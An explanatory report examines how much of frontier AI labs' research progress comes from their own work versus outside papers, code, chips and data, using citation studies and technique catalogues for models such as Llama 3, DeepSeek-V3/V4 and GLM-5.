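# How much of AI labs' research progress comes from their own outputs

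## What counts as a lab's own output, and why does the share matter?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. They build on outside work. Their staff read papers by academics and competitors, run software that outsiders maintain, train models on chips that other companies make, and buy training data from specialist firms. They also build on what they have already produced, including unpublished techniques, internal tools, datasets and, increasingly, work done with their existing models.

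A lab's own outputs are the ideas, code, datasets and models that it produces and then uses again in its research. Anything its research uses that another organisation produced is an outside input, whether the lab got it free, bought it or copied it. No published study measures how much of a lab's progress comes from each. Researchers have measured narrower things, such as whose papers a lab cites or how much of its code an AI wrote, and it is easy to mistake one of these for a measure of the lab's overall progress from its own outputs.

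### How labs make a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the lab adjusts those numbers until the network predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. In post-training, the lab makes the network useful to people by training it with example answers, human ratings and reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. Both stages use computing power, or compute, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

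The final training run, which produces the model a lab releases, takes a small part of the lab's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market, the estimates are 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The MiniMax figure is shaky because about 40% of the company's training total rests on a rough guess for one video model. The rest of the money went on experiments, generating synthetic data (training data that a model writes), testing ideas and models that the companies never released. Most research compute spending therefore goes toward finding out what works, which a lab can sometimes learn from others for much less.

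*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four activities: choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI R&D automation is the use of AI to carry out any part of this work. The term covers both a model that suggests hypotheses to a researcher and a team of artificial researchers that does all of it.

### Software progress and effective compute

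AI improves when labs spend more on chips, when chips get better, or when labs find better ways to use the chips they have. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls these better ways "software", which includes network design, training procedures, data and the tools around the finished model. Software progress is improvement from these sources rather than from more computing power. Many authors call it algorithmic progress, which is slightly misleading because it includes better data.

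Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), explains the usual way to measure gains from new methods. If a new method reaches the same level of ability with a third of the training compute, the efficiency gain is threefold. Effective compute is that gain multiplied by the compute the lab actually used, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁵. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies yearly growth of 4–5 times in training compute by a threefold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency to estimate that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year.

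The software part of that growth is very uncertain. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues for a much lower figure for the core learning algorithm. Excluding the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, it estimates a total gain of less than tenfold since 2018. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to because the lower one leaves out data and several other sources of improvement.

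Effective compute also has weaknesses, two of which matter for assigning credit. First, an improvement can be worth more at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function of compute. If an old method trains with compute C and a new one matches it with C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. When they compared a Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network, the gain was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. The value of an idea therefore depends partly on how many chips the lab has.

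The other weakness concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Ho points out that researchers normally count only the compute used to train the new model and ignore the compute that went into the stronger one. A lab that distils a rival's model will therefore appear to have made rapid software progress, even though much of that progress came from the rival's compute.

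### Inside or outside, staff or AI

Discussions of AI companies "building on their own work" often conflate how much of a lab's progress comes from inside the company with how much of that internal work is done by its AI rather than its staff. The two can vary independently, as these examples show.

| | People do the work | AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the lab** | A lab's researchers invent a training method | The lab's own model rewrites its training code |
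| **Outside the lab** | A university team publishes a new optimiser | A rival's model writes answers that the lab trains on |

Only the top right cell describes a feedback loop within one lab, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. If inside work brings 40% of a lab's gain and the lab's AI does half of that work, then 20% of the gain comes through this loop. Knowing one of these two shares isn't enough to work out the other. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, but this doesn't show how much of Anthropic's progress came from outside. Similarly, a lab could cite only its own papers and still have people doing all the research.

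MiniMax shows why the bottom right cell is needed. According to Anthropic's disclosure, which Denain and Wu cite, the company extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Although an AI generated that data, it was an outside input for MiniMax, and MiniMax's own progress did not make Claude a better source.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the whole research operation, staff included, as the self-improving system. On that view, a closed loop can include people, and it can be strong even with many human researchers, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. The delay they add weakens the loop in practice but doesn't break it.

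Something counts as a lab's own output if the lab was the last to make it, even if the lab relied on others to do so. Claude counts as Anthropic's own output when it writes Anthropic's code, although Anthropic trained it on text by millions of strangers and on other companies' chips. The definition has to stop somewhere, because tracing every input back to its origins would leave almost nothing that any lab made alone. But even when a lab's own outputs account for a high share of its research progress, the lab can still depend a good deal on what others made earlier.

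Labs also benefit from research that other organisations paid for, which economists call spillover. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists several channels between AI labs: gossip, staff who change employers, and researchers who reconstruct a rival's method from public hints. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several other labs followed within months. Their engineers did the reconstruction themselves, so a strict count would treat it as the labs' own work, even though OpenAI had removed most of the doubt about whether it was worth doing. Spillovers also run from small labs to large ones, and from universities to both.

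### Three kinds of share

Even when every input has been correctly sorted as coming from inside or outside the lab, "the share" can mean at least three things. The count share is the fraction of the items used (papers, techniques, software packages) that came from inside the lab. The gain share is the fraction of the measured improvement that came from those items. The counterfactual share is the fraction of progress that would be lost if one source of inputs were removed.

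A hypothetical lab adopts ten improvements in a year, which together raise its effective compute 32-fold, or five doublings. Seven of the improvements come from outside and account for two of the doublings. The lab made the other three, which account for the remaining three doublings, but none of them works without the seven from outside.

| | Count share | Gain share | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|
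| Three own improvements | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Seven outside improvements | 70% | 40% | 100% |

Without its own three improvements, the lab keeps two of its five doublings, losing 60% of its progress. Without the seven from outside, it loses all of its progress, because its own three stop working too. These counterfactual shares add up to 160% because the gains that need both sets of improvements are counted twice. It is therefore true that the lab made 30% of its improvements, that 60% of its progress depended on its own work, and that all of its progress depended on others' work.

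In practice, the number of techniques and the gains from them diverge more than this. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the Gundlach study, attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at the 2025 compute frontier to just two changes: the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of training data. The percentage depends on a long extrapolation, from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to models near 10²³. Still, if it is even roughly right, we can learn very little about where the gains came from by counting techniques.

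The share of a gain credited to each source can depend on the order in which the sources are counted. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment on small models, paired public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these gains would come to about 44-fold, but the joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so the two overlap. If both figures are gains over the 2019 starting point, data accounts for about nine-tenths of the joint improvement (measured in doublings) when counted first, but only about half when counted last. The experimenters call the two sources mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. That result applies to scores and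 does not translate directly to compute efficiency. They also warn that their models were too small to show the main benefit of many recipe changes, which was to make very large training runs workable.

Counterfactual shares measure dependence most directly, but they are the hardest to observe because they depend on what would have replaced the missing input. If a lab had not invented a technique, a competitor might have published it three months later, so the loss would be only three months. Outside inputs can also be replaced. For example, a lab that lost access to a free software library could write its own with some effort. The hypothetical lab had no such fallback, so its figure reached 100%.

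### Why forecasters care

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress focus on a single company. The central example of a software feedback loop in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* is the full automation of research and engineering inside frontier labs. Such a lab would have plenty of cheap research labour, but whether that labour could speed up its progress for long depends partly on what the lab still needs from others.

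*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an acceleration as self-sustaining when AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in inputs from outside the loop. For a single lab, those inputs include other people's papers, code, chips and data. Suppose the invented lab automates its research and goes from three improvements a year to thirty, while the outside world still supplies seven. If every three of its own need seven new ones from outside, twenty-seven of the thirty are useless. If its automated researchers can make the missing pieces themselves, the lab loses only some time and compute. Economists call the inputs complements in the first case, where each needs the other to be useful, and substitutes in the second, where one can replace the other.

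A lab's past dependence on outside research does not show which of these it faces. Labs read public papers because they are free and good, and might have been able to do the work themselves. Outsiders may also speed up, since labs sell them access to the same models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this wider case, in which several research sectors contribute to one another's progress and the acceleration need not be confined to one company. A lab that drew nearly all its ideas from a shared pool would then move faster without getting far ahead of rivals using the same pool.

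Dependence on outside work also distorts the data behind the forecasts. Forecasters estimate how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, so they must count that effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the usual counts of papers miss what academics contribute to labs and what one branch of AI contributes to another. Cunningham and colleagues ask the labs to publish, among other things, the share of their technical advances that AI produced. That would help a good deal, but the share would count every advance equally unless the labs weighted each one by its gain, and it would not show how many advances relied on outside work.

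The four main outside inputs differ in how easily a lab could replace them. Papers are mostly free, and a lab with enough researchers might rediscover many of the ideas in them. Much outside code is also free, and a lab with enough programming labour, which is the kind AI now supplies most readily, could in principle write its own. Chips are harder to replace because software cannot substitute for the factories that make them. Anthropic names chip fabrication and the expansion of the power grid as possible limits on progress. Data falls somewhere in between. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) put the revenues of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that sell human-labelled data, at around $1 billion each, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI labs. Models can write some of this data themselves, but it is unclear how much of the purchased data they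 can replace.

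## What do citations show about labs' use of outside research?

Published research is the easiest outside input to trace because researchers list the papers they build on. A lab whose papers mostly cite its own earlier work probably relies more on itself than a lab whose papers mostly cite universities and rivals. Economists have reasoned this way about companies for decades, and surveys suggest that citations follow real flows of knowledge, though with large errors. There is less evidence about AI labs because the main study treats the industry as one group and the leading labs have become more reluctant to publish.

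### Following ideas through patents

A patent lists earlier patents and papers that bear on the invention. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) used these lists to test whether inventors learn more from people nearby. A town full of chip engineers will produce many patents that cite one another even if the engineers never talk, so the three economists compared the citations with a control frequency that reflects how concentrated research in the field already was. Citations still came disproportionately from the same country, state and metropolitan area, although the effect faded with time.

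Self-citations by AI labs need a similar comparison. If a tenth of a lab's references are to its own papers, that could be a lot or a little, depending on how much of the relevant research the lab produced.

Patents also cite scientific papers, so researchers can use these citations to estimate how much industry relies on science from elsewhere. *The Increasing Linkage Between US Technology and Public Science* (Narin and colleagues, 1997) examined the papers cited on the front pages of US patents from 1987–88 and 1993–94. Universities, government laboratories and other public institutions had produced 73% of the papers that US industry's patents cited, and industrial scientists had produced the other 27%.

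The study concluded that US industry was "far from self-sufficient in science", according to AIP's *Study Demonstrates Importance of Publicly-funded Science to Industry* (1997). The researchers did the work for the National Science Foundation and hoped it would support the case for government funding. They also found that the link to science was strongest in biology and medicine, so the average may not hold for computing.

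The 27% combines citations to a company's own papers with citations to those of every other company. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, separated the two. They matched about 800,000 papers by US-listed manufacturers to the corporate patents that cited them between 1980 and 2015, and recorded whether each patent belonged to the company that published the paper. In an average year, a company's papers received 3.9 citations from its own patents and 8.6 from other companies' patents. To pick out rivals, they weighted each outside citation by how closely the two companies' sales overlapped, from zero for no shared markets to one for exactly the same markets. This cut the 8.6 to 3.1, so much of the outside use came from companies that were not close competitors.

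These figures show who used a company's science, not whose science the company used. But every citation that one company in the group received from another was also a citation the other company gave, so the group's totals can be read in both directions. About 31% of the group's citations to its own members' papers (3.9 out of 12.5) went to the citing company's own work. If the same proportion held within Narin's 27%, companies would have written about 8% of the papers their own patents cited. This estimate is crude because the samples and periods differ, and papers by foreign and unlisted companies would lower it. Still, it suggests that manufacturers' own researchers wrote only a small part of the science their patents drew on.

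Direct citations also go back only one step. If a patent cites one paper by the same company, and that paper builds on thirty university papers, a direct count gives the company all the credit. Jones and Ahmadpoor, whose work Kellogg Insight describes, traced these longer chains through nearly 5 million patents and 32 million journal articles. They gave a paper a distance of 1 if a patent cited it directly, and a higher number if it was linked to a patent only through other papers. Counting only papers at distance 1 fits the definition of a lab's own output as something the lab was the last to make, but it leaves out the outside work those papers built on.

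### How far to trust a citation

In aggregate, citations measure companies' use of science reasonably well. Arora and colleagues checked their citation measure against a 1994 survey of industrial research directors. Companies whose patents cited more science also reported that science contributed more to their projects, even after controlling for company size and industry.

Individual citations are much less reliable. *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, by Arts and Melluso, collects the survey evidence. Among patents whose inventors said they had relied on research, 30% to 65% cited no papers. Inventors also said that roughly 50–70% of the papers their patents cited had not been important to the invention. This is partly because patent references mark the legal limits of an invention, and examiners add some of them. Citations in academic papers have no such legal purpose, but in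 a survey of 9,000 academics, more than half of the papers they had cited had only a minor influence on them.

To find uncited borrowing, Arts and Melluso searched the text of 7.7 million US patents for noun phrases that had first appeared in scientific papers, such as "monoclonal antibody". They found at least one in 96% of patents, while only 22% cited a paper. The 96% figure overstates borrowing, since an inventor can pick up a phrase like "liquid crystal display" without learning anything from the original research. A more convincing test covered only cases with strong evidence that the inventor knew the source paper, for example because the inventor had helped write it. Even then, the patent cited the paper only 26% to 56% of the time.

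The uncited papers tended to be old. The average phrase was 46 years old when a patent reused it, but the average cited paper was only 10. People seem to stop citing ideas once everyone in the field knows them.

### Corporate money in AI papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) analyzes citations in AI research. Its data cover 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences, with about 1.8 million citations that AI papers made and 2.3 million that they received, from 1998 to 2022. Most of the analysis concerns the last five years of that period.

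The researchers classified each paper by the funders thanked in its acknowledgements, as recorded in Scopus, a commercial database of publications. One person checked the more frequent of the 78,333 funder names by hand, and software compared the rest with the resulting list of companies. Companies had funded 4,801 of the papers, public or non-profit bodies had funded 25,190, and 19,820 had no recorded funder.

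The study introduces a measure called the Citation Preference Ratio (CPR), which compares the citations a group of papers receives with the number one would expect from the group's size:

CPR(f) = C(f) ÷ [C × N(f) / N]

Here C(f) is the number of citations from AI papers to papers with funding type f, C is the number of citations to papers of all types, N(f) is the number of papers of type f, and N is the total number of papers. Industry-funded papers make up 9.6% of the collection. If citations were spread evenly across papers, 96 of every 1,000 would go to industry-funded ones, so 144 would give a ratio of 1.5. The ratio for industry-funded work had passed 1 by 2021. Because it includes citations from all AI researchers, it measures how popular corporate research has become but not which research companies themselves draw on.

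The other measure, Outgoing Relative Citational Prominence (ORCP), comes closer to that. For industry-funded papers it is

ORCP(f) = X(f) − Y(f)

where X(f) is the share of industry-funded papers' citations that goes to type f, and Y(f) is the average of that share across all three funding types. A positive number means that industry-funded papers cite type f more than the average does. For citations from industry to industry in 2018–2022, the result was 2%.

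This is a gap of two percentage points, not 2% more citations. The difference between industry and the other groups is small, but it is larger than this score because the average includes industry. For example, if industry-funded papers gave 15% of their citations to industry-funded work and the other two groups gave 12% each, the average would be 13%. Industry's score would then be 2 points, although the gap between industry and the others was 3 points.

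In the paper's results, publicly funded papers and papers with no recorded funder both favoured their own kind more strongly when citing than industry-funded papers did. This fits poorly with the paper's full title, which says that industry-funded work shows "greater insularity". Industry's insularity is better described as moderate, the word used in the discussion section.

The claim that industry-funded research increasingly cites itself is also weak. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references going to industry-funded work rose by 41% in industry-funded papers, but by 44% in publicly funded ones. In 2022, still only about 15% of the average industry-funded paper's references were to other industry-funded papers.

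The evidence that outsiders use corporate research is stronger. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for publicly funded papers and 10 for papers without a recorded funder. The study gives more prominence to the share of high-impact papers in each group (12%, 4% and 2%), but this comparison deserves less weight because the groups had different citation thresholds. The percentages match each group's h5-index (the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers, so a paper needed 570 citations to qualify in the industry group but 893 in the publicly funded group.

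The data limit what the study can show about frontier labs. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, is missing because the researchers could not match it in their version of Scopus. The data also end in 2022, before most of today's labs reached their present size. Acknowledgements are a poor guide to research that a company does itself. Google's employees have less reason to acknowledge Google's funding than a university team with a Google grant does, so a paper they write alone may end up in the unfunded group. Some of the 85% of references that seem to go to work outside industry could therefore be to papers by company staff.

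### From the industry to a single lab

Even a perfect measure of the industry's insularity would not show how much one lab relies on its own research. Suppose 15% of the references in OpenAI's papers are to industry-funded work. The industry score would be the same whether those references were all to Google and Meta papers or all to OpenAI's own. If companies cited only one another's papers, the industry would appear completely insular even though each company relied entirely on the others' research.

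Measuring a single lab's use of outside research would mean sorting each reference in its papers and technical reports by where the cited work came from. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) counts citations for each company separately, as well as how often large models use each company's techniques. However, it counts the citations that a company's papers receive, without separating the company's citations of itself from everyone else's.

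A self-citation study would also have to choose its benchmark carefully. OpenAI accounts for 163 of the 66,175 company papers in that dataset, or 0.25%. If 5% of OpenAI's references were to its own papers, it would be citing itself about twenty times as often as its share of the dataset would predict. That ratio would make OpenAI seem extremely insular, even though 95% of its references were to other people's work. The ratio is useful for studying whether labs favour their own research, but the 5% is the relevant figure for the count share.

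### Papers with the wrong owner

Sorting references by organisation requires a database that correctly records which organisation wrote each paper. Cottier and colleagues used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, and found its records particularly poor for OpenAI. Searching by institution returned 81 works, while searching for the company's name in the authors' raw affiliation text returned 236. The catalogue had not linked the GPT-3 paper, one of OpenAI's best-known publications, to OpenAI.

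The researchers took titles from OpenAI's website, matched them to the catalogue and added 82 works by hand. This raised the company's citation total from about 13,000 to 20,000, but citations per author per year fell from 163 to 96 because the added papers nearly doubled the number of authors.

One error inflated OpenAI's citation count. The original 2012 paper on AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, listed no company affiliations. A journal reprinted it in 2017, when one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, was working at OpenAI, and the catalogue credited the company with the paper and its 18,199 citations. The catalogue also mixed up the authors' affiliations, placing Sutskever at Google and Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues removed the paper.

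Missing links and incorrect links would both distort a count of self-citations. When the catalogue fails to link GPT-3 to OpenAI, OpenAI's citations of GPT-3 count as citations of outside research. When it wrongly links AlexNet to OpenAI, OpenAI's citations of AlexNet count as self-citations. Missing links were more common, so an uncorrected count would probably have made OpenAI look less reliant on its own research than it was.

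Citation counts also differ between databases, and the size of the difference varies by company. Semantic Scholar recorded 1.9 times as many citations as OpenAlex on average. The gap was largest for the labs most relevant to this report, at 4.2 times for OpenAI and 3.6 times for DeepMind. It isn't clear which database was more accurate.

Even with correct labels, some citations are hard to classify. Several people who wrote the GPT-3 paper later founded Anthropic, so when Anthropic cites it, the work counts as an outside input even though some of the people who did it now work at Anthropic. Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind in 2023, but Cottier and colleagues kept the two apart because they had long operated separately. Whether DeepMind's use of the Transformer, which came from Google, counts as outside research depends on whether Google and DeepMind are treated as one lab.

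### Labs are publishing less

Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of conference papers with industry funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. The number of these papers may not have fallen, because the field was growing fast. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, counted ten times as many papers at five leading conferences in 2024 as in 2014. The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% to 69% in the same decade, so the field as a whole is not becoming more closed.

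According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The report was based on accounts from seven current and former scientists. The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the researchers: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

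Labs also reveal less about the models they release. In Stanford's index of AI companies' transparency, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023. By 2025, Meta was last and OpenAI second to last among the six companies the index had covered every year (Stanford, 2025). Meta had released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, and Google released its report on Gemini 2.5 late. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or dataset sizes of several of their largest systems.

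Younger companies may never have published much. (Roughly) Daily, a blog, quotes a news report on a July 2026 preprint about privately held AI companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never played a leading role in a scientific paper, and together they accounted for one in every 1,000 AI papers in 2025. That group excludes Google and Meta, which are publicly traded, and includes many companies that don't train frontier models.

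Labs may have an economic reason to hold back research. Arora and colleagues found that companies produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. The pattern held when they compared each company with itself over time, though they didn't claim to have shown cause and effect. In the published version, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) conclude that companies are likely to cut research as a share of R&D when they become more sensitive to rivals using it. An AI lab could instead keep doing the research and stop publishing it.

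### Which way the count errs

Secrecy mainly hides a lab's own work, so citations can understate the lab's share. Suppose a model rests on 120 ideas, of which 90 came from outside papers, 10 from the lab's own papers and 20 from its unpublished work. The technical report can cite only the 100 published ideas, so the lab's share appears to be 10% when it is 25%.

The ideas that labs hide are also likely to be among the better ones. In the data on manufacturers, papers that a company's own patents cited received 1.1 citations on average from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for its other papers. Research that was useful inside the company tended to be useful outside it too, and labs have the most reason to hide this kind of research.

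Some outside work also goes uncited. A lab that reconstructs a rival's method from gossip has no paper to cite, and one that trains on a rival's outputs has little reason to disclose it. As labs publish less, more of what they learn from one another will come from these uncited sources.

Courtesy citations probably raise the share of citations that go to outside research. Authors cite papers to satisfy reviewers, to place their work within a field or to credit a test they ran, and most of these papers come from outside the lab because most papers do. A lab may also cite itself for publicity, which lowers that share.

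Citations understate the importance of outside research, especially older ideas, because papers don't cite everything they borrow. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so everything their staff learned from earlier textbooks came from outside, but very little of it appears in their references. This doesn't seem particular to companies, since the average reference was 4.8 years old in industry-funded papers and 4.9 years old in publicly funded ones.

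Secrecy is probably now the largest of these errors for the leading labs, so their references likely understate how many of the ideas they use are their own. The size of the understatement depends on how many unpublished techniques each lab uses, which outsiders cannot observe.

Secrecy can also make a lab appear to be growing more dependent on outside research when it is becoming less so. If a lab used to publish half of its new techniques and now publishes a tenth, its later papers have fewer of its own papers to cite. Its self-citation rate could then fall year after year even as it relied more on its own work.

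## Who invented the techniques inside frontier models?

A technical report cites many papers that had little effect on the model it describes. To exclude these, a researcher can list only the techniques that the developers built into the model, such as a type of layer, a training procedure, or a method of spreading the work across chips, and trace each one to the organisation that first published it. The fraction that came from the model's own developer is called a count share. For Meta and DeepSeek, the two developers with usable lists, it falls between a sixth and a half, depending on the model and on what counts as one technique.

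### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

The most useful list comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know how much compute it takes to invent a technique, and whether limits on compute would therefore slow AI research. He catalogued 36 pretraining techniques in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from three earlier versions. He counted a technique if the developers used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they used.

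DeepSeek-V3 has 17 of the 36 techniques, and according to Barnett, DeepSeek developed five of them (29%). He gives no such figure for Llama 3, but his table marks the techniques in each model, so it is possible to count them. A fresh count gives 24 for Llama 3, of which four (17%) came from Meta:

- a change to the way the model encodes word positions, which lets it handle longer texts (a higher "RoPE base frequency")
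- the removal of repeated lines from the training text
- Meta's formulas for choosing the size of the model and its dataset (the Llama 3 scaling laws)
- fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which splits a model's parameters across many chips

| | Own techniques | From other companies | From universities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 4 | 14 | 6 | 24 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 5 | 9 | 3 | 17 |

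Five techniques appear in both models, which is why the totals add up to more than 36.

Barnett labelled only seven of the 36 techniques academic, so techniques from outside a lab mostly come from other companies. Google, including DeepMind, published seven of the techniques in Llama 3, more than Meta did. The labels are crude because each technique has only one sector, even if company and university researchers developed it together.

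Two of DeepSeek's five techniques are also less clearly its own. One is a re-test of fill-in-the-middle, an OpenAI method that trains a model to complete a gap in a text. The other is DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, which Meta had already published. If each of these counts once, as an outside idea, DeepSeek invented three of 15 techniques, or 20%.

But adopting an outside idea can take a lot of work. DeepSeek had to test whether fill-in-the-middle, an idea from OpenAI, worked in its own models. By Barnett's estimates, those experiments used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a third more than the experiments in OpenAI's original paper.

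### How a technique moves between labs

Multi-token prediction has spread across at least three companies. A language model normally learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In April 2024, Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta published a way to train models to predict several tokens at once. This can improve the model, and it also lets the trained model write faster by drafting a few tokens ahead and checking them together instead of writing them one at a time.

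Meta's experiments used more compute than any others in Barnett's catalogue, but he lists the technique only for DeepSeek-V3, a flagship model that used the research Meta had paid for. DeepSeek adapted the technique by December 2024 and kept it unchanged in its next main model, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, then found a weakness in DeepSeek's version. *GLM-5* (2026), its report with Tsinghua University, explains that DeepSeek had trained one extra prediction layer but used it to draft two tokens, which made the second one less reliable. Z.ai trained three such layers with shared parameters. On Z.ai's private test prompts, the average accepted draft was 2.76 tokens long, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

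It isn't obvious who should get the credit for multi-token prediction in GLM-5. Meta published the paper that DeepSeek and Z.ai both cite, DeepSeek made the version that Z.ai started from, and Z.ai made the version in GLM-5. DeepSeek-V4's report also cites a 2020 paper by Qi and colleagues, so Meta might not get the credit even if it went to whoever published first.

Techniques can also move between labs in both directions. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Z.ai trained its models with Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training) that neither company had invented. With Muon, a model using latent attention scored 48.9 on BBH, a reasoning test, well below the 53.3 scored by a model using an older kind of attention. Z.ai then applied Muon separately to each attention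 head (one of the parallel units that determine which earlier words matter), and the latent-attention model's score rose to 51.8.

Seven months later, DeepSeek used the same approach. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, as further evidence that it works. The citations don't establish whether DeepSeek learned the approach from Z.ai or found it independently. Kimi K3 uses both Moonshot's own attention method, in 69 of its 93 layers, and a variant of DeepSeek's latent attention, in the other 24, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

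Z.ai's experiments also give some idea of what a lab would lose without an outside technique. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which picks out the relevant parts of a long text instead of comparing every word with every other. Z.ai adapted its model to this method with 20 billion tokens of extra training, about 2% of what DeepSeek had used. Z.ai had also developed two alternatives, which lost 5.7 and 8.3 points on a test with very long texts, while DeepSeek's method lost less than half a point.

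The comparison is rough because Z.ai tested the alternatives on a different model. Still, Z.ai could have used an alternative with some loss of quality. The counterfactual share of DeepSeek's method in this case was therefore well below 100%, even though Z.ai's report lists the method first among its technical contributions.

### Ten models in 2023

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI made a broader count two years before Barnett. They took techniques from a survey of language models and checked which of them appeared in the ten largest publicly documented models as of June 2023. Unlike Barnett, they included techniques from post-training and from the use of finished models. Their final list has 26 techniques.

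They counted an adoption each time one of the ten models used a technique:

| Origin | Techniques | Adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 |

These figures show which companies' techniques the models used, but they don't separate a company's use of its own techniques from use by others. The list of ten models gives a minimum for use by others. The study excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for lack of public information, so none of the ten models was OpenAI's, and all 19 adoptions of its techniques were by other developers. Google made one of the models, PaLM, which could have used each of Google's 14 techniques only once, so at least 41 of the 55 adoptions of Google's techniques, about three-quarters, were by other developers. Meta made two of the models, so at least seven of the 13 adoptions of its techniques were by other developers.

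The study doesn't measure how much companies owe to universities, because it excluded techniques with only academic authors, such as Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers.

The list also depended on judgement. Cottier and colleagues treated prompting a model with examples as an OpenAI technique, and without it Meta would have ranked above OpenAI. They dropped weight decay, a standard way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, because it could be traced to a 1943 mathematics paper. They also dropped restarting an unstable training run from an earlier point. Only some developers had reported doing this, but the researchers suspected many others did it too.

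### DeepSeek-V4 and other recent models

Barnett's catalogue ends with models from 2024, but DeepSeek-V4's report credits its sources well enough for a similar count. Its sections on the model's architecture and optimiser describe 15 main techniques with a known origin. Six are DeepSeek's:

- its design for a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network
- its method for balancing the work between those experts
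- three related attention methods for long texts
- manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which carry information between layers

The other nine came from outside DeepSeek: the Transformer, multi-query attention, multi-token prediction, the original hyper-connections, hash routing, rotary position embeddings, attention sinks, Muon and AdamW. DeepSeek's share by count is therefore 40%. If the two re-tested ideas count as outside work, DeepSeek made three of the eight V3 techniques in the same categories of Barnett's table, or 38%. Its share hardly changed even though the number of techniques nearly doubled.

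Neither percentage is very firm. If the three attention methods count as one, DeepSeek's share in V4 falls to four of 13, or 31%. The report also describes at least five pieces of in-house engineering, such as a program that lets chips exchange data while they calculate. Adding these five and two more outside techniques cited elsewhere in the report raises the share to 11 of 22, or 50%.

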